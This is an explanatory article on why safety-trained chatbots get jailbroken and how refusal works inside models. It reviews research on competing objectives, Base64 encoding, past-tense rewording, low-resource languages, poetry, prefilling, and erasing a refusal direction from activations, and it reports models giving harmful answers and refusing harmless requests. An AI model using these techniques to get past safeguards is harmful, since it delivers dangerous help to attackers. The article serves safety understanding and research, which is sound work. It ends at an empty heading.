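# Why safety-trained chatbots are jailbroken so quickly, and what their refusals rest on

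## What is a jailbreak, and what does it get past?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that bypasses its safeguards and obtains output its developer wants it to withhold, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon. The word comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Users can jailbreak a chatbot without altering its software, for example by rewording a request, putting it inside a story, translating it into another language, or surrounding it with further instructions. Jailbreaks for OpenAI's ChatGPT spread on social media from its first release in 2022, and developers have been training their models against them ever since.

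Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak in *Jailbroken*. The attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for something the developer has trained the model to avoid, then submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model responds with an on-topic answer to P. In their setting, the attacker has only the chat window and cannot see the model's parameters or training data, or edit the developer's standing instructions. The researchers scored only whether the model gave an on-topic answer, not whether the answer was correct.

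### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, pretrained its recent model Claude Fable 5.1 on a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Developers filter this material, but a network that has learned to predict chemistry textbooks, medical papers and computer code has also learned a lot that could be used to hurt people.

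Given a question, a pretrained network may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer uses instruction tuning, which trains it further on requests paired with good answers until it does what a user asks.

Safety training then teaches the model to decline some of those requests. Some of the training uses examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. The rest uses preference feedback, in which the model writes two or more answers to the same request, a person or another AI model picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, and also to attack its models on purpose. In practice the stages overlap, since a single round of preference training can reward both helpful and safe answers.

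Safety training of this kind changes which answer is most probable. It can do this without deleting anything from the model, and usually does. While training a model, Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and it uses a helpful-only model as the attacker in its own security tests. Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses: the training objectives can conflict, and safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining did.

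### The layers around the model

Users talk to a system that contains the model along with other parts. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, comes before anything the user writes. Separate automated systems called classifiers check requests, answers or the model's internal states and block those they classify as dangerous. Access rules determine who may use which version. Monitoring past traffic for patterns of misuse comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can expose an account that keeps asking. The term "safeguards" covers all of these and the safety training itself.

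Researchers can measure how much a single layer contributes by switching the others off. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in production. The model alone gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. Adding the system prompt, a page of instructions from Anthropic's consumer website, raised this to 99.53% and cut failures to about a tenth. The grading was strict. For example, many of the failures without the system prompt were answers that discouraged drug use but still gave practical details.

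Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two products with the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. To interpret a claim that "the model" resists jailbreaks, readers therefore need to know which layers of protection were running.

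Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes setting them to block some requests that are probably innocent, a "safety margin" that makes a dangerous request less likely to slip through. As a result, users face more over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell which layer produced a refusal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, sent four leading models 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, without using a jailbreak. It recorded how often the provider's system rejected a request before the model began to answer. Claude Fable 5's provider rejected every request at this stage. Google's system rejected nearly all the biological requests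 to Gemini 3.1 Pro but almost none of the others. Yet Gemini complied with only one of the 360 requests, even with ten tries at each. Its refusals on explosives and hacking must therefore have come from a later layer, most likely the model's own safety training. An attacker who can persuade the model to comply has fewer other safeguards to get past on those topics than on biology.

Conversely, an attack can work on the model but fail on the system. Anthropic found that its first generation of jailbreak classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped most of the attacks that could defeat the safety training.

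### What does not count as a jailbreak

Prompt injection is the attack most similar to jailbreaking. In its indirect form, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them while working for the user. The user is then the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Usage varies, though. Real Python, a programming site, notes that planted text can itself contain a jailbreak, and that OWASP, whose list of security risks for language models is the most cited in the field, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

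A second kind of attack, closely related to jailbreaking, is to change the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a modest amount of further training, or edit the model's internal computations while it runs. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, also counts modifying the weights as a jailbreak. Keeping the two apart is more useful because they call for different defences. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the user controls how it runs and can leave out any classifier. A company that hosts its own model controls both the weights and the outer layers, so an attacker can only work through the text they send.

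Some requests need no jailbreak because the model simply answers them. In the same FAR.AI test, xAI's Grok 4.5 complied at least once in ten tries with 15 of the 180 more technical requests, seven of them on radiological and nuclear matters, with nobody trying to trick it. A study of jailbreaks needs this baseline, or answers the model would have given anyway will be wrongly attributed to the attack.

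Companies and attackers also disagree about whether a given output was worth blocking. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. The company has an obvious interest in a narrow definition, but its point has some merit, because a screenshot of a chatbot discussing explosives may show only information that is already in library books.

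### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on what the scorer accepts as an answer and on how many tries count as one attempt. Timm and colleagues counted a response as a jailbreak only if it complied, was relevant to the original goal, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared checklist. When people checked 600 of these automated verdicts, they found that the scorer had wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, so its success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

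A high average can still hide a trick that works on only one topic. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin or slightly past it, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests the safeguards of most leading developers, contrasted universal jailbreaks with one-off toxic remarks. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique for getting accurate harmful information across the many exchanges that a serious project needs.

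Breadth matters when a project needs many answers. Suppose it needs ten in a row, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A technique that works half the time gets all ten answers in about one project in a thousand, while one that works 95% of the time does so in about six in ten. Real attackers can retry and rephrase, so their odds are better, but the broader technique still succeeds more often. Studies define "universal" differently. FAR.AI's definition is success on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain, so a technique could be universal for explosives and useless for biology. In its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic gives a breadth score of zero to a technique that works on only one software vulnerability.

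### Activations, directions and probes

Researchers can look inside a model as well as observe whether it refuses or complies. As a model reads text, each of its many layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. (These layers are stages of computation within the network, unrelated to the layers of safeguards.) Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea.

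Imagine a model with just two numbers per request, so that every request is a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose the harmful requests cluster around the point (5, 4) and the harmless ones around (1, 1). The arrow from the second centre to the first is (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), and this arrow is a direction: moving along it, requests look more and more like the harmful group. The length of the arrow is 5, so the position of any request (x, y) along it is

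score = (4x + 3y) / 5.

The harmful centre scores 6.4 and the harmless centre 1.4. A cut-off halfway between them, at 3.9, gives us a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the activations. A new request at (4, 2) scores 4.4, so the probe labels it harmful without using the text of the request.

Researchers use the same method on real models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, looked for a refusal direction in two small open-weight models by taking the average activations over prompts the models had refused and subtracting the average over prompts they had not.

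A model "represents" harm if such a pattern exists in its activations and stands for harm. This doesn't imply that the model is conscious or has a conscience. A probe that works on new requests is only weak evidence for the pattern, because it may be detecting something that is merely correlated with harm, such as the word "bomb". A stronger test is to change the pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The chat models they tested refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing one direction from the models' activations made them refuse far less and produce unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions.

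In the graph-paper example, if the model refused every harmful request in the sample and answered every harmless one, the arrow could stand for either "this is harmful" or "I am about to refuse", and more measurements on that sample wouldn't show which. Distinguishing the two requires harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers, and jailbreaks provide many of the latter.

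### Recognising a request as harmful, and answering it

A chatbot that can explain in detail why a request is dangerous may still fulfil it when the user asks differently. Timm and colleagues asked each of their four models only to judge whether each of the 360 requests was harmful. Three of the models labelled all 360 harmful, and Grok 4.5 labelled 359. Numerous universal jailbreaks still worked against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on those same requests.

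The researchers counted a blocked question as a "harmful" label, so a perfect score for Claude Fable 5 may owe more to its outer filter than to the model. This is little concern for Gemini on explosives or cyber requests. Its filter had let every plain request through, so Gemini itself could evidently classify these requests as harmful.

The researchers asked the model to label only the bare requests, never the jailbroken versions, so it remains open whether it could still detect the harm in a disguised request. Perhaps the new wording hides the harm, and the model answers because it detects nothing wrong. Or perhaps it detects the harm as clearly as before but still complies, because whatever triggers refusal is no longer connected to whatever recognises danger. The transcript of a successful jailbreak can look identical in both cases. More training on disguised requests might help in the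 first case, while in the second the model already contains a warning signal that a probe might be able to read.

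## Why does training a chatbot to refuse leave gaps?

When a model is jailbroken, its safety training has failed to carry over to the request, whether the model missed the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Wei and colleagues attributed these failures to two weaknesses, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization, terms that researchers still use. They tested this explanation by designing new attacks around each weakness.

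### Competing objectives

A chatbot is trained to predict text, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in everyday use, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or producing very improbable text.

One such attack tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The instruction looks innocent, and training penalises models for refusing innocent instructions, so the model complies. A refusal is then unlikely to follow, because in ordinary writing people who have just agreed to something seldom decline it in the next sentence. Another attack sets style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. This makes the model less likely to start refusing, and once it has started to answer, pretraining makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

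Wei and colleagues traced the conflict to the training objective. OpenAI based GPT-4 on an earlier method, InstructGPT, which rewards the answers people prefer but also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The penalty for drifting ties the finished model to the original one. If we leave the text-prediction term aside, the model that scores best on this objective satisfies

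odds of refusing = original odds of refusing × e^(r/β),

where r is the extra reward for refusing instead of answering and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the last factor is 1,000. If the original model refuses a plain harmful request once for every ten times it answers, the trained model refuses it 100 times for every time it answers. Now suppose that after an enthusiastic opening the original model would refuse only once in 100,000 times. The same factor of 1,000 raises the odds to just 1 in 100, so the trained model nearly always answers. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows how a large reward for refusing can still be too small in some contexts.

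### Mismatched generalization

The second weakness is that safety training covers less than pretraining. Pretraining gives a model abilities that no refusal example involves, so a harmful request that relies on one of them can get a competent answer instead of a refusal.

Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Large models learn to read it during pretraining, but safety training probably contains few harmful requests written that way, though this is a guess because developers don't publish their safety data. The same reasoning applies to ciphers, synonyms for sensitive words, other languages and unusual output formats.

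### The 2023 experiments

The researchers tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers had already worked on this kind of material. They then ran the three best attacks against GPT-4 and Claude on another 317 requests, which they had not looked at while designing the attacks, and labelled all the answers by hand.

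Without an attack, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 requests and Claude to none. The best single attack, which combined several simple techniques, succeeded on 94% of them with GPT-4, and a similar attack succeeded on 84% with Claude. On the 317 new requests, the highest success rates were 93% for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude. An attacker who could choose a different method for each request would have succeeded on all 32 with every model.

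They also altered individual attacks to check why they worked. Asking GPT-4 to open with the enthusiastic phrase succeeded on seven of the 32 requests, while asking it to open with a plain greeting succeeded on two. The style rules succeeded on eight, but on none when they were reversed to encourage apologies. Base64 succeeded on 11 when both the request and the answer were encoded, and on three when only the request was. The numbers are small, but they changed in the direction the explanation implied.

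### Why scale alone would not help

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would fix neither weakness. The same training objectives would still conflict in a larger model. Mismatched generalization might get worse, because larger models acquire new abilities that safety training must also cover.

Requests encoded in Base64 are an example of this. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them, so 91% of its replies were unclear and only 3% were harmful. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to about a third. Other attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The most popular role-play prompt of the time succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. The larger model was therefore vulnerable to different attacks, not simply to more of them.

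The researchers concluded that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot block a harmful request written in it.

### Changing the tense

If mismatched generalization is real, changing the form of a request while keeping its meaning should be enough to get past refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a very small change in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past, then sent up to 20 rewordings of each request to eight models.

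Repeatedly rewording requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, and a single rewording achieved 57%. The rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B, the most resistant of the eight models. GPT-4 judged whether these attacks succeeded. Under a stricter judge, the rate on GPT-4o was 65%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The future tense worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

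The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 2% of the training data and ordinary conversations made up the rest, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. A modest amount of data was therefore enough to teach the model to refuse past-tense requests, even on topics absent from the new examples. But the model also refused more harmless requests on sensitive topics, with the rate rising from 3% before the extra training to 6% with the smaller share of new examples and 22% with the larger share.

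It is debatable whether a past-tense question is the same request. Someone asking how people made a weapon in the 1940s may be interested in history. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a follow-up on models that handle images as well as text, found that mechanically changing the verbs to the past tense worked much less well than rewriting the whole request as a historical question. Much of the effect evidently comes from the historical framing, which changes the apparent purpose of the request as well as its grammar.

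### Changing the language

Translation preserves more of a request's meaning. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried four low-resource languages (languages with little text available for training) would have succeeded at least once on 79% of the requests. With four high-resource languages, including Italian and Mandarin, the attacker would have succeeded at least once on 11%.

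The attack stopped working well in languages GPT-4 understood poorly. In Hmong, two thirds of its replies were unclear, often because it only identified the language or translated the request. This fits Wei and colleagues' account, in which a mismatch requires a form that the model can handle but its safety training doesn't cover. A form too obscure for the model should therefore fail as an attack.

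People can run into this gap without meaning to. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages and sent them to ChatGPT without any other tricks. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 0.63% of the time in English and 10.19% on average in the other languages, reaching 28% in Bengali, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. GPT-4's rates were 0.95% and 5.96%.

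Deng and colleagues also tried a fix. They had ChatGPT expand a few English examples into 50 pairs of requests and answers, 30% of them about unsafe requests, and translate these into the same nine languages. Fine-tuning on the 500 pairs cut the average unsafe rate from 10.19% to 3.95%. Raising the share of safety examples made the model safer but worse on general tests. They trained and tested on the same languages, so the result shows that developers can fill a known gap but leaves open whether the fix would extend to other languages.

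The gap persists in later models. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested three small open-weight models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They seldom refused harmless requests in either group, and their activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the low-resource languages. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), also reports that models are less safe in languages with fewer resources, citing a 2026 study of 12 Indic languages among others.

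### Putting the request into verse

A poem can be in good English and still look nothing like a typical harmful request. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems containing harmful requests and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies (*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, 2025). On average, 62% of the attempts succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano answered none.

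Skilled authors might have made those 20 poems unusually effective, so the researchers also had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. On average, the chatbots gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests in prose and 43% in verse. The increase varied widely between companies. DeepSeek's models went from 10% to 72%, while Anthropic's went from 2% to 5% and OpenAI's from 2% to 9%. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer harmful answers to verse than to prose. Bisconti and colleagues did not test what happens when a developer adds verse to the safety training.

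Several of the same researchers later tried to find which feature of poetry was responsible. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) removed poetic devices from harmful poems and added them to harmful prose, using the open-weight model Qwen3-14B and 30 pairs of prompts. No single device decided the outcome. Adding rhyme turned seven of the 30 prose refusals into harmful answers, but only because the rhyme required replacing a typical danger word with a synonym. Swapping the explicit vocabulary between the poems and the prose consistently changed the outcome. The poems seem to work by combining an unfamiliar style with the absence of words the model had learned to refuse, so this is partly a test of keyword shortcuts.

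### Do newer models have the same gaps?

In the broadest follow-up, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in five styles, including theological debate, bureaucratic prose and stream of consciousness. Across 31 models, 3.84% of the original requests succeeded, compared with about 55% of the rewritten ones. Among the leading models of early 2026, rewritten requests succeeded 15.6% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2% with GPT-5.4 and 73.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

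This benchmark changes more than style, because each prompt also gives the model an analytical task, such as interpreting a text and deriving a procedure from it. The researchers included these tasks to create competing objectives. They also instructed their automated judges to label doubtful answers unsafe, which may inflate the rates. But the same judges scored the original requests at under 4%, so that instruction can't account for most of the difference.

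Newer systems can also block older attacks. When *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) repeated its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier attacks it used for comparison either failed or were blocked before reaching the model. Success rates from 2023 or 2024 are therefore good evidence of how safety training generalises but a poor guide to how easy it is to jailbreak a current product.

### Why refusal examples cannot settle the rule

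The developer hopes the model will learn the rule "refuse whatever is harmful" from a finite set of examples, but many other rules fit the same examples.

Suppose requests differ in only three ways: harmful or harmless, English or Zulu, present or past tense. That makes eight kinds of request. A rule assigns "refuse" or "answer" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Now suppose every training example is in present-tense English, with the harmful ones refused and the harmless ones answered. The examples determine the response to two of the eight kinds and leave six open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training data perfectly. These include the rule the developer wanted, but also "refuse harmful requests in present-tense English and answer everything else". A developer can't distinguish these two rules by their scores on the training data.

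Adding refusals of harmful past-tense requests in English rules out half of the 64. The remaining 32 still include "refuse everything in the past tense," and the developer needs harmless past-tense examples to exclude it. This is why adding refusals alone risks over-refusal, and why Andriushchenko and Flammarion mixed in ordinary conversations. Real requests differ in far more than three ways. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million kinds of request, too many for anyone to write examples of each.

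What the network learned in pretraining makes some of the rules that fit the training examples much easier to acquire than others. If training picked among these rules at random, models would fail on almost every new wording, but they refuse most harmful requests they have never seen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusals carry over between languages because a model represents the same idea similarly in each, whereas past and present tense need distinct representations. This is a hypothesis, and the results for Zulu and Scots Gaelic show that transfer between languages has limits too. But since the examples leave the rule open, the model's existing representations determine which one it learns, in ways the developer neither chose nor can easily inspect.

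### Does the account predict anything?

Wei and colleagues' account is in some respects better than one that could be made to fit any jailbreak after the fact. They used it to build new attacks, which worked on requests that had not been used to develop them. They also listed translation as a likely weak point three months before Yong and colleagues published their results. The account also implies that an attack in an obscure form should fail on a model too weak to understand it, as Base64 did on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Hmong often did on GPT-4.

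This account is much worse at predicting which forms will work, and how well. It gives no reason to expect that the past tense would work better than the future tense, or that verse would work well against DeepSeek's models but barely work against Anthropic's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered two explanations for the difference between tenses: the training data may contain more harmful requests phrased as future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more benign. Outsiders can't check the first explanation without seeing the data. Researchers often infer that a form was missing from safety training because the model failed on it, then use its absence to explain the failure, which is circular. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly for closed models.

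The boundary between the two weaknesses is also unclear. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes requests made "for educational purposes" as competing objectives. A question about how people did something in the past closely resembles an educational request, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion class it as mismatched generalization. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) assigns poems mainly to one category and stories mainly to the other, but says that in practice "both mechanisms likely operate simultaneously".

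There is only weak evidence that the categories call for different repairs, as they should if the difference between them is real. More examples ought to fix a gap in coverage but not a conflict built into the training objective. Yet Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the 2023 tests, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, although Wei and colleagues count role play as an exploit of competing objectives. The model also refused a harmless request made inside the same role play. When Yong and colleagues tried the enthusiastic-opening attack on a later version of GPT-4, it succeeded only 2.5% of the time, and Base64 had dropped to 0.2%. Developers had evidently managed to suppress examples of both kinds. Wei and colleagues could reply that for every request, some other attack still worked on Claude, so training had removed particular prompts and left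 the underlying conflict in place. That is plausible, but removing particular prompts can leave a coverage gap in place too.

The argument about scale has held up in its modest form, which is that size alone doesn't close the gap. Size doesn't reliably widen the gap either, and which company trained the model matters far more. In the GPT-5 family, larger models were somewhat more vulnerable to verse, which succeeded 1.5% of the time against nano, 3.7% against mini and 6.1% against the full model. Against Google's three Gemini 2.5 models, it succeeded between 65% and 67% of the time, whatever their size. In the 2026 benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were both more resistant than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

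*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for these failures are still not well understood, and tries to make the 2023 account more precise by specifying which domains of language each stage of training covers. A fair test would need a model whose safety data is public. Researchers could then measure how much each new form of request differs from the refusal examples, and use that to predict which attacks will succeed before running them.

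## How is refusal produced inside the model?

Because the training examples don't determine which refusal rule a model learns, researchers have examined trained models to find out. Some compared a model's word-by-word predictions with those of the same model before safety training. Others changed the model's activations and checked whether it still refused. Both approaches suggest that refusal is a small addition to an already capable model, although later work suggests that this account is too simple.

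### Safety training changes mainly the opening words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one and adds it to the text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to find where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open-weight models of about seven billion parameters each, with their base versions, which had only been through pretraining.

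The researchers gave both versions the same harmful request and the same first part of a harmful answer, then measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the chat model's probability for token w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8, D is about 1.54. If both models give 0.6 and 0.4 to the two candidates twenty tokens later, D is zero, and safety training has made no difference at that point.

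Across harmful answers to 330 requests, the Llama and Gemma chat models diverged from their base models much more at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have.

The refusals were also formulaic. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with phrases like these. Without such an opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Adding one lowered the rates to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training therefore only had to make the models begin a refusal, because the base models could already complete it.

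Starting the chat model's answer with compliant text, which researchers call prefilling, had the opposite effect. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, Llama's chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and only to 57.0% with forty, so most of the effect came from the first five.

Such a model can still pass ordinary safety tests because it rarely begins a harmful answer on its own. If the answer's first token has a probability of 0.001, and the rest has a probability of 0.9 given that token, the model produces the complete answer with a probability of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or less than once in a thousand tries. An attacker who can supply the first token gets the answer nine times in ten.

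A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence that the opening of an answer matters. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions at the first five tokens and a weak penalty at later tokens. The resulting model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

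### Why the training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to what models see during training. People who write example refusals refuse from the first sentence, so the examples don't show a harmful answer being broken off partway through. In preference training, the model is scored on answers it wrote itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, there is rarely any harmful text later in the answer to penalise.

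*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why a long example refusal teaches a model so little after its first sentence. When a model trains on an example, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, then 1 − p is 0.95. If it gives the word after "I cannot help with" a probability of 0.9, then 1 − p is only 0.1, and the model has little left to learn from that word.

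Lyu and colleagues prove that later tokens provide very little training signal if the base model is nearly certain of each one. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, token probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at roughly 0.5, well short of near-certainty. The theory can therefore explain why later tokens contribute less to training, but not why they would contribute almost nothing.

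The theory also implies that a harmful passage tends to lead to more harmful text wherever it appears, and the researchers found that such a passage could redirect an answer even after a long refusal. If they are right, extending refusal a fixed number of tokens deeper into the answer would only partly solve the problem. Some newer training methods, including those in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026), do make the effect of safety training reach further.

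### Why an answer that starts compliantly keeps going

A compliant opening might work by switching off some safety mechanism, or through ordinary text prediction, as Wei and colleagues proposed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) distinguished between these explanations by running the same test on a model with no safety training.

Kwon found that a compliant opening to the answer reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. In the base version, stopping the early part of the answer from drawing on that opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of information from elsewhere in the text left it at 64%. A base model has no safety training to switch off, so most of the opening's effect must come from ordinary text prediction. Kwon found a small additional effect specific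 to the chat model, but could not determine whether the opening was actively suppressing refusal there.

The choice between refusing and complying is made over several tokens. Kwon tried to restore refusal in the chat model by strengthening an internal harm signal at different points in a short answer. Strengthening it over the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as many as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it over the second half restored refusal in only 6% of cases, and strengthening it at just the first token did so in 9%.

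There is some evidence that the first words of a deployed model's reply also influence the rest of it. For a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to detect a bomb, spelling out the word "bomb" letter by letter. The model refused this harmless question, saying it did not give advice about "creating" explosives. The researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that the first words of the refusal had pushed it to name something it would refuse to do. When they suppressed the internal features associated with refusing, the sentence continued with "bomb detection" instead. They had previously found that the same pressure towards consistency kept the model complying during a partly successful jailbreak.

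### A direction that controls refusal

The other line of evidence comes from activations. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one they computed

r = (1/n) Σ x(h) − (1/m) Σ x(s),

where x stands for the model's activations, h runs over n harmful requests and s over m harmless ones. They used 128 requests of each kind. The result, r, corresponds to the arrow between the two clusters on the graph paper in the first section.

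The researchers took the activations just after the end of the user's request, where the model is about to begin its answer. Each pair of layer and token position gave one candidate for r. They kept the candidate that had the strongest effect on refusal in a validation set while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Because they had chosen it for its effect on that set, they then tested it on new requests.

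On the graph paper, the harmful requests centred on (5, 4) and the harmless ones on (1, 1). Erasing the arrow's direction removes the part of each point that lies along it. Both centres then land on (−0.12, 0.16), so any later step that relied on the distance between them can no longer use it. In the real models, erasing the direction removed most refusals. Adding it produced some odd ones. When asked for the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

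These interventions are causal evidence that the direction affects refusal. Erasing it left the models' other abilities largely intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics tests changed by 1.5 points or less, while scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The truthfulness test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a chat model might otherwise refuse to answer.

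Llama-2 was a partial exception. With the direction erased, it gave harmful answers to 61% to 80% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests when it ran without its usual system prompt, but only 4% to 23% with it. Qwen models gave harmful answers to about 75% to 84% either way. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's doesn't, but further tests suggested that the wording alone could not explain the difference between the models. In Llama-2, at least, the system prompt could evidently still produce refusals after the direction was erased.

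*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines when a refusal direction appears during training. It uses OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes snapshots from many stages of training. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent in the base model. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The result was above chance, so pretraining had left a faint precursor, but most of the direction came from later training. This fits the idea that refusal is added to an existing model.

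### How adversarial suffixes weaken the signal

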